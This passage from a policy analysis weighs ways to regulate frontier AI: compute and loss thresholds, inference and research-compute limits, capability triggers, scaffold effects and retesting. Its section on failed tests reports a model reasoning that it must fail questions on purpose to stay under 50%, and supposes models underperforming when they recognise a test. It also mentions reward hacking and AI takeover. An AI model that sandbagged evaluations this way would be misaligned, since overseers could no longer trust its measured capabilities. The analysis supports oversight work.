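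Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the final model, for instance by changing the training schedule near the end. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by doing this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contains a Z. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

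Comparing the loss of different companies' models is difficult even if everyone is honest. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word, the one that uses 1.3 tokens per word has a loss of 0.92 per token and the one that uses 1.8 has a loss of 0.67. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

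Another concern is that a limit could change where developers put their effort. Kaplan expects them to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. This could make the models less safe, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score by unwanted means. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, the models with the largest and strongest pretraining misbehaved least. This evidence is preliminary because the strongest models also showed the most signs of recognising a test. A limit on all training would similarly encourage developers to invest in scaffolds.

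The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Larsen and colleagues belong, supports a loss limit with reservations. The group expects the limit to slow progress but considers it weaker than other proposals and thinks a lasting slowdown would need further measures. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. The group also warns of an overhang, in which companies would keep discovering better training methods during the limit and could use them all at once when it ended. Scaffolds could add to the overhang, because a new model released after a long pause could immediately use every scaffold built in the meantime.

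### Thresholds as a first filter

Many of these problems matter less if a compute threshold only determines which models need a closer look. Heim and Koessler defend this use. They want a threshold to trigger notification and testing, and the test results to determine most of the precautions a developer must take. Regulators could require some precautions as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided they can lift those precautions if testing shows the model is safe.

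Some supporters of compute thresholds accept that capability tests and risk estimates track danger better than compute does, but these take more work and their results come later. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods usually gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, small companies mostly fall below the threshold.

A compute threshold can tolerate errors when used as a filter that would make it ineffective as a cap. If the threshold is too low, some harmless models are tested unnecessarily, and if it is too high, regulators can still find a missed model by other means. Scaffolds weaken the filter little as long as the most dangerous systems use models from developers who already have to report. The filter fails when someone combines a model below the threshold with a scaffold or tool that makes up the difference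 in capability, because nothing then prompts a regulator to examine either.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually took about 1% as much, and at most 14% in the ordinary cases they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since grown a great deal, which weakens their argument and favours the broader totals that the EU and California use.

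Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, criticized compute thresholds more fundamentally in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), doubting that training compute is a good proxy for risk and arguing that fixed thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised relevant problems but overlooked the limited role that thresholds play in existing rules. Both positions have held up in part. Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker's prediction about the 10^26 threshold, but nobody has found another measure that is available as early and as easy to check.

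In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI describes three problems with compute thresholds:

1. **Some training compute adds far more capability than the rest.** OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, although o1 also reasons for longer before answering.
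2. **Totals leave out some of the compute that contributes to a model.** In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Rules typically count only the small model's training. They also omit the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.
3. **Tools and scaffolds add capability after training.** OpenAI's o3 performed significantly better with tools than without them, and Claude Code makes Claude a far better programmer than the model is alone. Epoch AI expects this blind spot to grow as system design improves.

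A more complete count of compute could reduce the first two problems. For example, regulators could give reinforcement learning more weight, or add a share of the large model's compute to the small model's total. Researchers don't yet know what the weights should be. A more complete count would not fix the third problem, because a scaffold can add a lot of capability with hardly any compute to count. Epoch AI still considers thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine, alongside direct tests and rules for particular applications or companies.

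### Capabilities that a training limit does restrict

A training limit most affects tasks where the model has to do the difficult reasoning itself. For example, automated scaffold search barely improved GPT-3.5's answers to doctoral-level science questions, and DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as stronger models in AISI's cyberattack tests. For tasks like these, the multiplier may be small enough to allow for in planning, at least until scaffolds improve.

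A limit also slows the growth of capability across all tasks. Training compute has historically grown about fourfold a year, according to Heim and Koessler. If training methods add a factor of 3 and scaffolds a factor of 2, as in the safety-margin table, the combined effect is the same as multiplying compute by 24 each year. Freezing training compute would leave a factor of 6, so progress on a logarithmic scale would continue at ln 6 / ln 24, or about 56%, of its former pace. The figure could be lower if research on methods needs large training runs, or higher if companies move their best engineers from training to scaffolds.

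The limit also affects who can build the strongest models and how many such models exist. A developer that stays under it cannot simply scale up a known method, and regulators can check large training runs more easily than software. But once a model is in use, the limit does not cap how much capability people can add to it.

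## What a limit on inference or research compute can bound

A limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute people use to run a model, so an obvious extension is to count inference as well. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* argues that rapid growth in inference after a model's release could undermine rules based on training compute. A limit on inference could apply to each task, or to all the inference that one operator (the person or organisation running the agents) uses in a year. A government could also limit the compute that an AI company uses for research, including training runs, experiments and the inference that supports them.

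### How capability rises with the token budget

In 2026 AISI ran leading models at a range of token budgets on tasks from five fields. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports these results:

| Field | Test | Token budget | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions | Humanity's Last Exam | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rose by about 22% |
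| Cybersecurity | AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Over 100 million | The latest models scored higher than with smaller budgets |
| Healthcare | HealthBench | Beyond the usual budget | No further improvement |

AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. They help little where feedback is weak or missing.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. For 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Token use rose roughly as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI roughly estimates that an hour's work takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions, although those figures rise faster than the fitted curve.

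For the strongest models, a twentyfold increase in the token budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million, lengthened the time horizon on cyber tasks sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. If the relationship is smooth, halving the budget would shorten the time horizon by a little over a third.

An inference limit would have had much less effect on older models. According to AISI, until recently many models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work or could not recover from failures. Measured progress over the past year was about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so a limit would hold back the newest models most, which is the best argument for having one.

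### A limit on each task

A token limit per task could prevent AI models from completing long tasks on which success still rises with token use. However, each more efficient scaffold would make the limit less strict. If AISI's improved scaffold reduced token use on cyber tasks by the same proportion at larger budgets, a limit of 50 million tokens would have to fall to about 6.5 million to have the same effect.

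A limit stated in FLOP would favour small models. With 2 × 10^19 FLOP, an operator could process 100 million tokens with the example model, or a billion tokens with a model that has 10 billion active parameters.

It is also hard to say where one task ends and the next begins. When an agent nears the limit, its scaffold can save notes to a file and start a new agent that continues from them. To enforce the limit, a provider would have to read customers' sessions to work out which ones belong to the same task.

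### A limit on each operator

A yearly total avoids the need to define a task. Suppose a government set the limit at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the training compute of the example model. An operator could then run 600,000 tasks of 100 million tokens each, or more than 1,600 a day. That would take about 770 H100s running all year. At the $85 that AISI paid for a run of this length with Claude Opus 4.6, the tasks would cost about $51 million.

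Such a limit restricts the scale of an operation, for example how many networks an attacker can target at once, but does little to prevent a single success. The first Mythos Preview version succeeded in 30% of its attempts on AISI's simulated network. At that rate, nine attempts have a 96% chance of at least one success. Nine attempts would take the example model 1.8 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/67,000 of the yearly allowance.

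To prevent a single run of 100 million tokens, the limit would have to be below 2 × 10^19 FLOP. That much compute is only enough for 100 ordinary agent tasks of a million tokens each, and a programmer who ran ten a day would use it up in two working weeks.

Any limit in between would depend on an accurate count. Operators could divide their work among several accounts or run downloaded models on their own chips. One H100 has enough computing power for about 790 of the long runs in a year, and the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities have enough for about 12,600.

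### The HAWK attack and the DNA search

Two Anthropic projects show how these limits would apply to expensive work. The first involves HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method of proving that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK that two years of expert review had missed. For the smallest version of HAWK, the weakness cut the expected work to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

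Several agents worked on HAWK in a scaffold similar to Claude Code, with access to mathematical software and published papers. One agent dismissed the key idea too early, but another made it work. A researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography gave occasional guidance, mostly on managing the project. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

Anthropic gives no token count for HAWK. A second project, against a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, cost about the same and produced a billion output tokens. Generating that many tokens would take the example model 2 × 10^20 FLOP, and processing input would add more. At the price Vals AI recorded for Claude Opus 5, $100,000 would pay for about 85 billion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That second estimate is probably too high, because much of an agent's input is stored text that takes little new computation.

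The AES project also shows why a per-task limit would be hard to apply. In the first runs, the model treated the problem as hopeless. After one message from the researcher, it rewrote its scaffold to make the agents look for new ideas. Later agents continued from reports that earlier agents had left, so the work did not depend on any single session.

The second case is a search of DNA databases. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 agents ran for 21 hours, or roughly 20,000 agent-hours, and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. The new system's function is unknown. If each agent used between 1 million and 100 million tokens, the search would take between 1.9 × 10^20 and 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP with the example model.

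How much the agents contributed is in dispute. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that humans provided "only high-level direction". *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result essentially the same as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Human guidance can greatly narrow a search, and a measure of compute would not include it.

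The table treats each project as the only work of a separate operator, since Anthropic itself also runs its models for many other purposes.

| Limit | HAWK attack | DNA search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens per task | Over the limit as a single task, possibly under it if each agent's session counts separately | Probably over the limit as a single task, possibly under it if each agent counts separately |
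| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP per operator per year | Under 0.2% of the allowance | Under 0.2% of the allowance |
| 10^20 FLOP per operator per year | Over the limit | Over the limit |
| Compute for research on AI capabilities | Probably not counted, because the subject is cryptography | Probably not counted, because the subject is biology |

A yearly limit of 10^20 FLOP would have flagged both projects. It would also flag a software company whose 50 programmers each ran ten ordinary agent tasks in one day. Total compute alone would not distinguish the company from someone attacking a signature scheme.

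### Moving company compute away from research

In November 2026 several researchers proposed limiting the compute that AI companies spend on research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that limiting research compute, unlike only delaying training runs, would also slow the discovery of better methods and so reduce the overhang.

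*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how a company could keep the records. A database would list every job with its chip type, running time and chip-hours. For research jobs, the company would also record the owner, code and datasets, and link each job to any agents it started. For inference, it would record the account, model and number of tokens, along with the transcript unless the company has agreed not to keep the customer's data. It would also link internal inference to any research jobs launched by that inference.

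The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to classify each job. "Capabilities" compute includes anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals, which a third party would audit. Dean and Larsen give an example of how a company might change its allocation:

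| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count as capabilities compute, so its share falls from 66% to 20%. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research) by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to set up stronger controls.

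### Scaffold research under a research limit

The plan needs a workable definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want one that is simple to apply and hard for companies to exploit. They also want restrictions on the activities it covers to slow AI progress substantially. They would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress, but they treat activities that use little compute as negligible. Misclassifying an activity that accounts for only a tiny share of the total hardly changes that total.

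This is sound accounting, but scaffold research can use very little compute. A company with 100,000 H100s and a 20% limit would have 20,000 for capabilities work. The hundred rounds of scaffold revision described in the first section would use about nine H100s for four weeks, less than 0.05% of that allowance. Even if auditors classified every job correctly, the company could keep all its scaffold research and meet the limit by cutting larger projects. The gains from that research may be large, since OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC Prize's public games by changing two settings.

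The proposed checks would also tend to miss a small project that a company had put in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. The example company would have 11,000 H100s in that category, so a project using nine of them would have about a 2.4% chance of appearing in a given report. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be 6,000 H100s, far more than the 900 needed for the automated search of 10,000 scaffold designs.

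Supporters of a research limit can reply that new ideas still need testing at scale. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* estimates how much this slows AI research in general. It assumes that software accounts for two fifths of AI progress and guesses that limited compute removes about 25% of the acceleration AI labour would otherwise bring. If AI labour could make software research three times as fast, overall progress would speed up by a factor of

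2/5 × (2 × (1 − 0.25) + 1) + 3/5 = 1.6

Without the compute bottleneck, the factor would be 1.8.

The bottleneck is probably weaker for scaffolds today, but it could become much stronger as agents take on longer tasks. The table shows the compute the example model would need for a hundred tests of 500 tasks each.

| Tokens per task | Compute (FLOP) | H100s for 28 days | Share of the 20,000-chip allowance |
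|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 million | 1.1 × 10^22 | 9 | under 0.05% |
| 100 million | 10^24 | 830 | 4% |
| 1 billion | 10^25 | 8,300 | 41% |

With tasks of a billion tokens, the company would have to give up a lot of other research to keep testing scaffolds this way. It could test on 50 tasks instead of 500 and use a tenth of the compute, but at a 50% success rate the standard error would rise from about 2 percentage points to 7, so small improvements would be hard to detect. The company could also test on short tasks and hope the gains carry over to long ones.

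A research limit also applies only to AI companies, while anyone can develop scaffolds. In Dean and Larsen's example, customers would get more than twice as much inference and could use some of it to build and test scaffolds. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests enforcing a temporary pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference, which could give outside developers even more inference. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for risky automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff to other goals, which could include new AI applications. Many of these are scaffolds around existing models.

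Westover and Sheffield see outside access as a benefit because it spreads power and knowledge of what models can do. But it also creates a loophole that Lifland identifies. A company could do its own AI research with another company's model, and the inference would appear in the other company's records as ordinary customer use.

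## Triggers based on measured capability

A capability trigger is a rule that takes effect when tests show, or experts reasonably expect, that a system can do a specified thing. The rule applies whether the ability comes from training, a scaffold, a tool or a large token budget, so it can cover capability gains that compute limits miss. However, it needs a reliable measurement of capability, and a test score depends on how much effort testers put into getting it.

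### From a harm to a duty

Several AI companies have written capability triggers into their own safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a detailed example. Its trigger for cyberattacks works in five steps:

1. Google names the harm, which is a cyberattack that does damage on a severe scale.
2. It works out the main ways a model could lead to that harm and defines the smallest set of abilities that would be enough. Google calls this a critical capability level. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add to the expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI.
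3. Testers run "early warning evaluations". They try to add suitable scaffolds and inference compute, so that the results reflect the systems people are likely to build with the model.
4. Google sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so that a model does not reach that level unnoticed before the next full assessment.
5. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google analyses the risk and plans a response. For a model at the critical level, it recommends protecting the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminals. A company body also has to approve a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe, before outsiders get access.

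Because of the third step, the tests cover a system instead of a bare model. The framework is less precise about the second step, since it gives no score or amount of harm that defines the critical level. Google can also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders would need to see the evidence to tell whether Google had instead lowered its standard.

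Companies choose among tests that differ greatly in cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of test. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts think attackers lack, such as practical laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long part of a harmless imitation of the attack, with and without the model, to measure how much the model helps.

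The duty can be to restrict access. In September 2026, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now.

A company can also rewrite its own commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. Laws can make such policies more binding. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

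### The European Commission's power to designate

The European Union's AI Act has a broader trigger. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

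Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the criteria for such a decision, including the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the number of users and the model's results on benchmarks and evaluations. The entry on evaluations mentions the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to", so the Commission could consider at least part of a scaffold.

To designate a model under the Act, the Commission has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, not that it could cause a particular harm. This could make the trigger hard to use against a scaffolded model, because a small model that a scaffold makes dangerous in one field may be far behind the most advanced models in everything else. Designation also puts the duties on the model's provider, even if someone else wrote the scaffold.

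### One model with two scores

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* reports that Pimpale and colleagues (2025) measured Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. If a rule took effect at 50%, a tester using low elicitation would find the model below the threshold, while a tester using high elicitation would find the same weights above it.

Published scores tend to trail the best available systems. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 4,766 papers that evaluated language models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier at the time of its tests. For rough scale, GPT-4o and o1 are 15.5 points apart on the AECI, Anthropic's version of that index. Some of the gap may come from testing older or cheaper models rather than from weak scaffolds, but a regulator who relied on published papers would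 still tend to underestimate what people can already do.

Good elicitation takes skilled work. METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and did less for the others. It treats the resulting figures as reasonable lower bounds.

Comparisons between models seem more stable than the scores themselves. Ndzomga (2026) evaluated 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made absolute scores harder to predict, but the models stayed in much the same order. This helps relative assessments, which depend mainly on the order being right. But they also depend on the earlier assessment of the older model. If a new scaffold makes that model dangerous, developers need to reassess every model they approved by comparison with it.

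### How large a margin to leave

A rule can allow for later scaffolds by taking effect at a score below the dangerous one. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a success rate c, the next test is t years away, and better scaffolds raise the log-odds of success by g a year. The alert should then take effect at a success rate a, where

log-odds of a = log-odds of c − g × t

The difference between 33% and 62.2% is about 1.2 in log-odds. The table shows what the alert level would be if a year of work on scaffolds added that much, but this yearly rate is invented.

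| Dangerous success rate | Alert with yearly tests | Alert with tests every six months | Alert with tests every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| 50% | 23% | 35% | 43% |
| 80% | 55% | 69% | 75% |

Frequent tests allow a smaller margin, so fewer harmless models set off the alert. But scaffolds don't improve at a steady rate. OpenAI nearly tripled a model's score on ARC Prize's puzzle games by changing two settings, and a margin based on average yearly improvement would not have covered that jump. A margin also cannot allow for a tool that gives the system a completely new ability, so testers have to connect the tool and try it.

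### Who tests again, when and with what

Google fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier judgement. But a better scaffold published by an outsider doesn't create a new version of the model. Google's reviewers may consider improvements that come after an assessment, and the company's monitoring of released models may lead it to revise a safety case. For misuse risks, however, the framework sets no date or event when Google must retest an unchanged model.

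Other policies may specify less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes 12 company policies that cover accountability, but only nine of them cover how often to evaluate models and only seven cover elicitation.

A rule that covers later scaffolds has to assign the retest to someone. The developer is the obvious choice for a model it hosts, because it has the weights and can see how customers use the model. The developer of an open-weight model may have lost interest or gone out of business, so a public body such as AISI would be a safer choice.

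The rule could require a retest every six months, and an extra one after a serious incident or when a public scaffold clearly beats the one used in the last test. Testers would need the best public scaffolds, the tools relevant to the harm and a token budget that a serious attacker could afford. The model calls would probably cost less than the engineers' time. AISI paid $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts on its simulated network would cost $850.

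### What a failed attempt proves

Tests can prove that a system has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each attempt. It will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, and the testers may then conclude that it can't do the task. An attacker who can make 50 attempts with the same agent without being locked out has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

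Testers can reduce this problem by running more attempts and scoring partial progress, as AISI does when it counts the steps an agent completes. They also need the margin for better scaffolds. Even so, a lower bound on a dangerous ability is more direct evidence than a compute total, which does not measure any particular ability.

A model may also score lower on a test than it could. LLMBase's *OpenAI releases anti-scheming research results for AI models* describes a model that wrote in its reasoning that it had to fail some questions on purpose to avoid scoring above 50%. It then answered four of ten questions correctly.

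Even a modest drop in effort during a test could keep a model below an alert threshold. Suppose the threshold is solving 13% of a set of cyberattack tasks. A model that can solve 16%, but solves only 10% when it recognises a test, would not trigger the alert.

Testers can look for such a gap by presenting similar work once as a test of dangerous abilities and once as an ordinary job, then comparing the scores. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether low scores come from refusals or deliberate underperformance, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its assessment of biological and chemical risks. But the comparison works only if the model treats at least one version as ordinary work, and it is hard to disguise a test of how to attack a power station that way.

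### Testing after training

Unlike a compute estimate, a capability test can only be run once the model exists. By then, someone could steal the model, and the company's own staff may already be using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access.

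Developers can get some warning before training ends. Google applies its process to various checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests measuring how well a partly trained model predicts scientific text, and Kaplan notes that pretraining loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. None of these methods can predict the effect of a scaffold that nobody has written yet. Later additions can only be tested after training, and a compute threshold gives no earlier warning of them.

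### Models that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts a model can add safeguards or cut off access after a bad retest. It can't do either for copies of the weights that people have already downloaded, so the test before an open release has to allow for every scaffold people might build while the model is still useful. If we use the table's invented rate and a period of three years, an ability that becomes dangerous at a 50% success rate would need an alert at about 3%. A margin that wide would stop the release of many models that might never become dangerous.

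Existing open models can also weaken the triggers for new ones. When Google decides whether to release a model, it considers whether similarly capable models with fewer safeguards are already public, because if they are, its own release would add little risk. This makes sense for each decision taken separately, but one careless open release can then relax the standard for every company with a similar policy.

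### Tests that another state can trust

An international agreement based on capability would require states to believe one another's test results. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart, a secure test would need to run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents private and can prove which code it is running. Both sides would approve the code in advance. The inspectors would also need proof that the tested model was the one the other state had trained or deployed, since that state could otherwise submit a weaker model.

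That proof would not be enough for a scaffolded system, because a state could submit the right model but run it in a poor scaffold with a small token budget. To prevent this, both sides would have to agree on the scaffold, the tools and the budget, or let inspectors bring their own scaffold into the protected environment. Inspectors might be reluctant to bring their best scaffold if it was secret.

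The technology is not ready for this use. MIRI expects basic versions of these methods soon, but warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. It also points out that capabilities are improving faster than evaluators' ability to test them, a problem that would remain even with perfectly secure chips.

Trust is difficult even between a company and an evaluator it has invited. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust, which a rival government is unlikely to do.

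### Ways to combine the measures

Many proposals use both compute and capability. In the simplest combination, which Heim and Koessler recommend, a compute threshold is the first filter and test results set most of the duties. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal starts this way. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually replace compute thresholds with capability-based ones, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

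Under the same proposal, developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would make it harder to choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the regular risk reports and independent evaluation go further than the laws of California and New York.

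A regulator could also watch several indicators together. Kaplan argues that a complete system of limits would have to make up for the weaknesses of pretraining loss, and Larsen and colleagues would use loss only alongside other measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Lorica thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

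The rule for combining indicators matters as much as the choice of indicators. Suppose each of three independent indicators misses 30% of dangerous developments and gives a false alarm for 10% of harmless ones. If any one indicator crossing its limit is enough to trigger action, the rule misses 2.7% of dangerous developments but gives a false alarm for 27% of harmless ones. Requiring all three to cross their limits almost eliminates false alarms, but misses about 66% of dangerous developments. Real indicators are not independent, and a scaffold written outside Anthropic could leave all of the company's indicators unchanged.

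Another option is to regulate large developers instead of individual models. California's SB 53 partly does this, since its heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A law could go further and apply security, testing and reporting duties to everything such a company builds, including small models and scaffolds it uses only internally. The company could not escape these duties by training a model just below a threshold. But the duties would not apply to small companies and independent programmers, who can also build scaffolds.

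### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law that combines several of these approaches. In June 2026, Axios quoted him calling for the release of unsafe frontier models to be "blocked or reversed" (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the company with access similar to an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole.

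The speed limit is a capability trigger that imposes a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it for research on more capable models. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) gives the proposed legal period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that this wait could become longer over time.

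In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude models might follow once AI starts to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

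They could also improve the previous model's scaffold. Anthropic's commitment, as Häggström quotes it, restricts only the use of the new model, so a company could spend the waiting period making its previous model a better researcher without any new training or breach of the commitment.

### A scaffold published a year later

Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European Union's threshold. At release, it solves 15% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and experts consider 50% dangerous. A year later, an outside programmer publishes a free scaffold that raises the model's score to 60%, a jump of about 2.1 in log-odds. Even the yearly alert level of 23% was above the model's score at release, so it would have given no warning.

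| Approach | When the developer releases the model | When the scaffold appears |
|---|---|---|
| Compute filter, then capability tests | No test, because the model is below the filter | The compute total stays the same. In the EU, the Commission could designate the model, if someone alerts it and it finds the legal test met. |
| Several indicators | Nothing unusual | Loss and the company's internal indicators stay the same. Only a new benchmark run in the new scaffold would reveal the change. |
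| Duties on large developers | A test, if the developer is large | A large developer may have to test again. A small one and the programmer have no duties. |
| Amodei's plan | A test, if the law covers the model, with a result of 15% | The waiting period does not apply, because the model is not at the frontier. A government could reverse the release if someone found the danger. |

In every row, the outcome depends on someone retesting the old model with the new scaffold. Any of the four approaches could include a retest rule. It would be easiest to enforce on large developers, which regulators already know, and hardest under a compute filter, because regulators might have no record of the model.

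If the developer hosts the model, it can respond quickly to a retest by blocking the dangerous requests, checking who its customers are or withdrawing the model. If the weights are public, the result can only help other people prepare. A government could warn the owners of vulnerable software, speed up repairs and ask code-sharing sites to remove the scaffold, though copies would probably survive.

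These rules are all hardest to apply to the programmer who writes the scaffold. A duty to test every scaffold before publishing it would fall on millions of people, most of whom write harmless software. A narrower duty could cover only scaffolds designed for attacks, but a general-purpose one might be just as effective for attacks. Liability after the fact does not need a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. Applying that standard to an individual who published free code, rather than to a company, would require a court to decide what that person could reasonably have foreseen.
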